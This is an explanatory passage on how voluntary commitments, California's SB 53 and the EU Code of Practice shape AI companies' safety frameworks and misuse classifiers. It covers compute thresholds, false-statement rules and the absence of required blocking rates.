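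Anthropic published its thresholds in September 2023, two months after the White House commitments, which contain no thresholds, and eight months before the Seoul commitments. Governments seem to have taken up an idea that at least one company was already using and asked others to adopt it. When the UK government announced the Seoul signatories, it said that companies would publish frameworks "where they have not done so already".

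Signing also did not ensure that a company used classifiers. Mistral and Zhipu.ai, the Chinese developer now known as Z.ai, both signed in Seoul. There is little public evidence that Mistral runs a weapons classifier on its own service, and Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 in 2026. The commitments had no penalties, and companies with less capable models could reasonably argue that they had not reached any threshold.

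The countries that promised to work on shared thresholds do not appear to have determined how companies define theirs either, since in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI still measured uplift against the tools available in different years. It is easier to show that governments influenced the quality of the classifiers. OpenAI patched the weaknesses that UK AISI found in ChatGPT agent's safeguards, although no law required it to accept the testing.

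A government's action clearly led to a new classifier in one case. After the United States imposed export controls on Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier to block the technique that had caused the dispute. That classifier dealt with cyberattacks, and the government used its export powers, not a law about AI safeguards.

### Whether the law now holds classifiers in place

California's SB 53 makes a company's published framework legally binding, with civil penalties for violating it. Legislators acknowledge in the law's opening findings that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, but explain that reporting had been inconsistent and the public needed something more dependable.

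SB 53 protects classifiers indirectly. A company whose framework promises only a result can replace its classifiers with anything else that achieves it. The company can also weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Companies are still revising their frameworks under the law. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, and OpenAI plans to revise its own.

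The ban on false statements may have a stronger effect. It prohibits a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk or whether it follows its framework, unless it spoke in good faith and with reasonable grounds. Outsiders still cannot check directly whether safeguards are always on, but a company now takes a legal risk if it claims to monitor all its traffic while knowing that it does not.

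The law may not cover every model that has these classifiers. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Longterm Wiki cites an estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. If that is right and counts all the relevant training, GPT-5 would fall outside the law's definition, even though OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, so the same estimate would put GPT-5 within its rules.

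The EU's Code also comes closer to requiring classifiers. A company that follows it may release a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin in case people get around its safeguards. It must often use measures that are at least "state of the art". As more companies adopt classifiers, a developer that offers a dangerous model as a hosted service will find it harder to argue that refusal training alone meets that standard. The Code would still allow a company to replace classifiers with another method that works equally well or better.

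Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies that decline can show in other ways that they comply with the law. The European Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers, but its influence may extend further. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the chapter could indicate the norms that will shape global expectations. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the chapter, with additions from company policies and SB 53. A developer that starts from the template would therefore base its own framework on the EU's rules.

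None of these laws specifies how much a classifier should block. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions on Fable 5 in June 2026 and greatly relaxed the restrictions in August. Neither SB 53 nor the Code sets a recall or false-positive rate that would have prevented either decision. The Code encourages developers to find ways of reducing biological risk "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", but leaves them to decide which reductions are undue.
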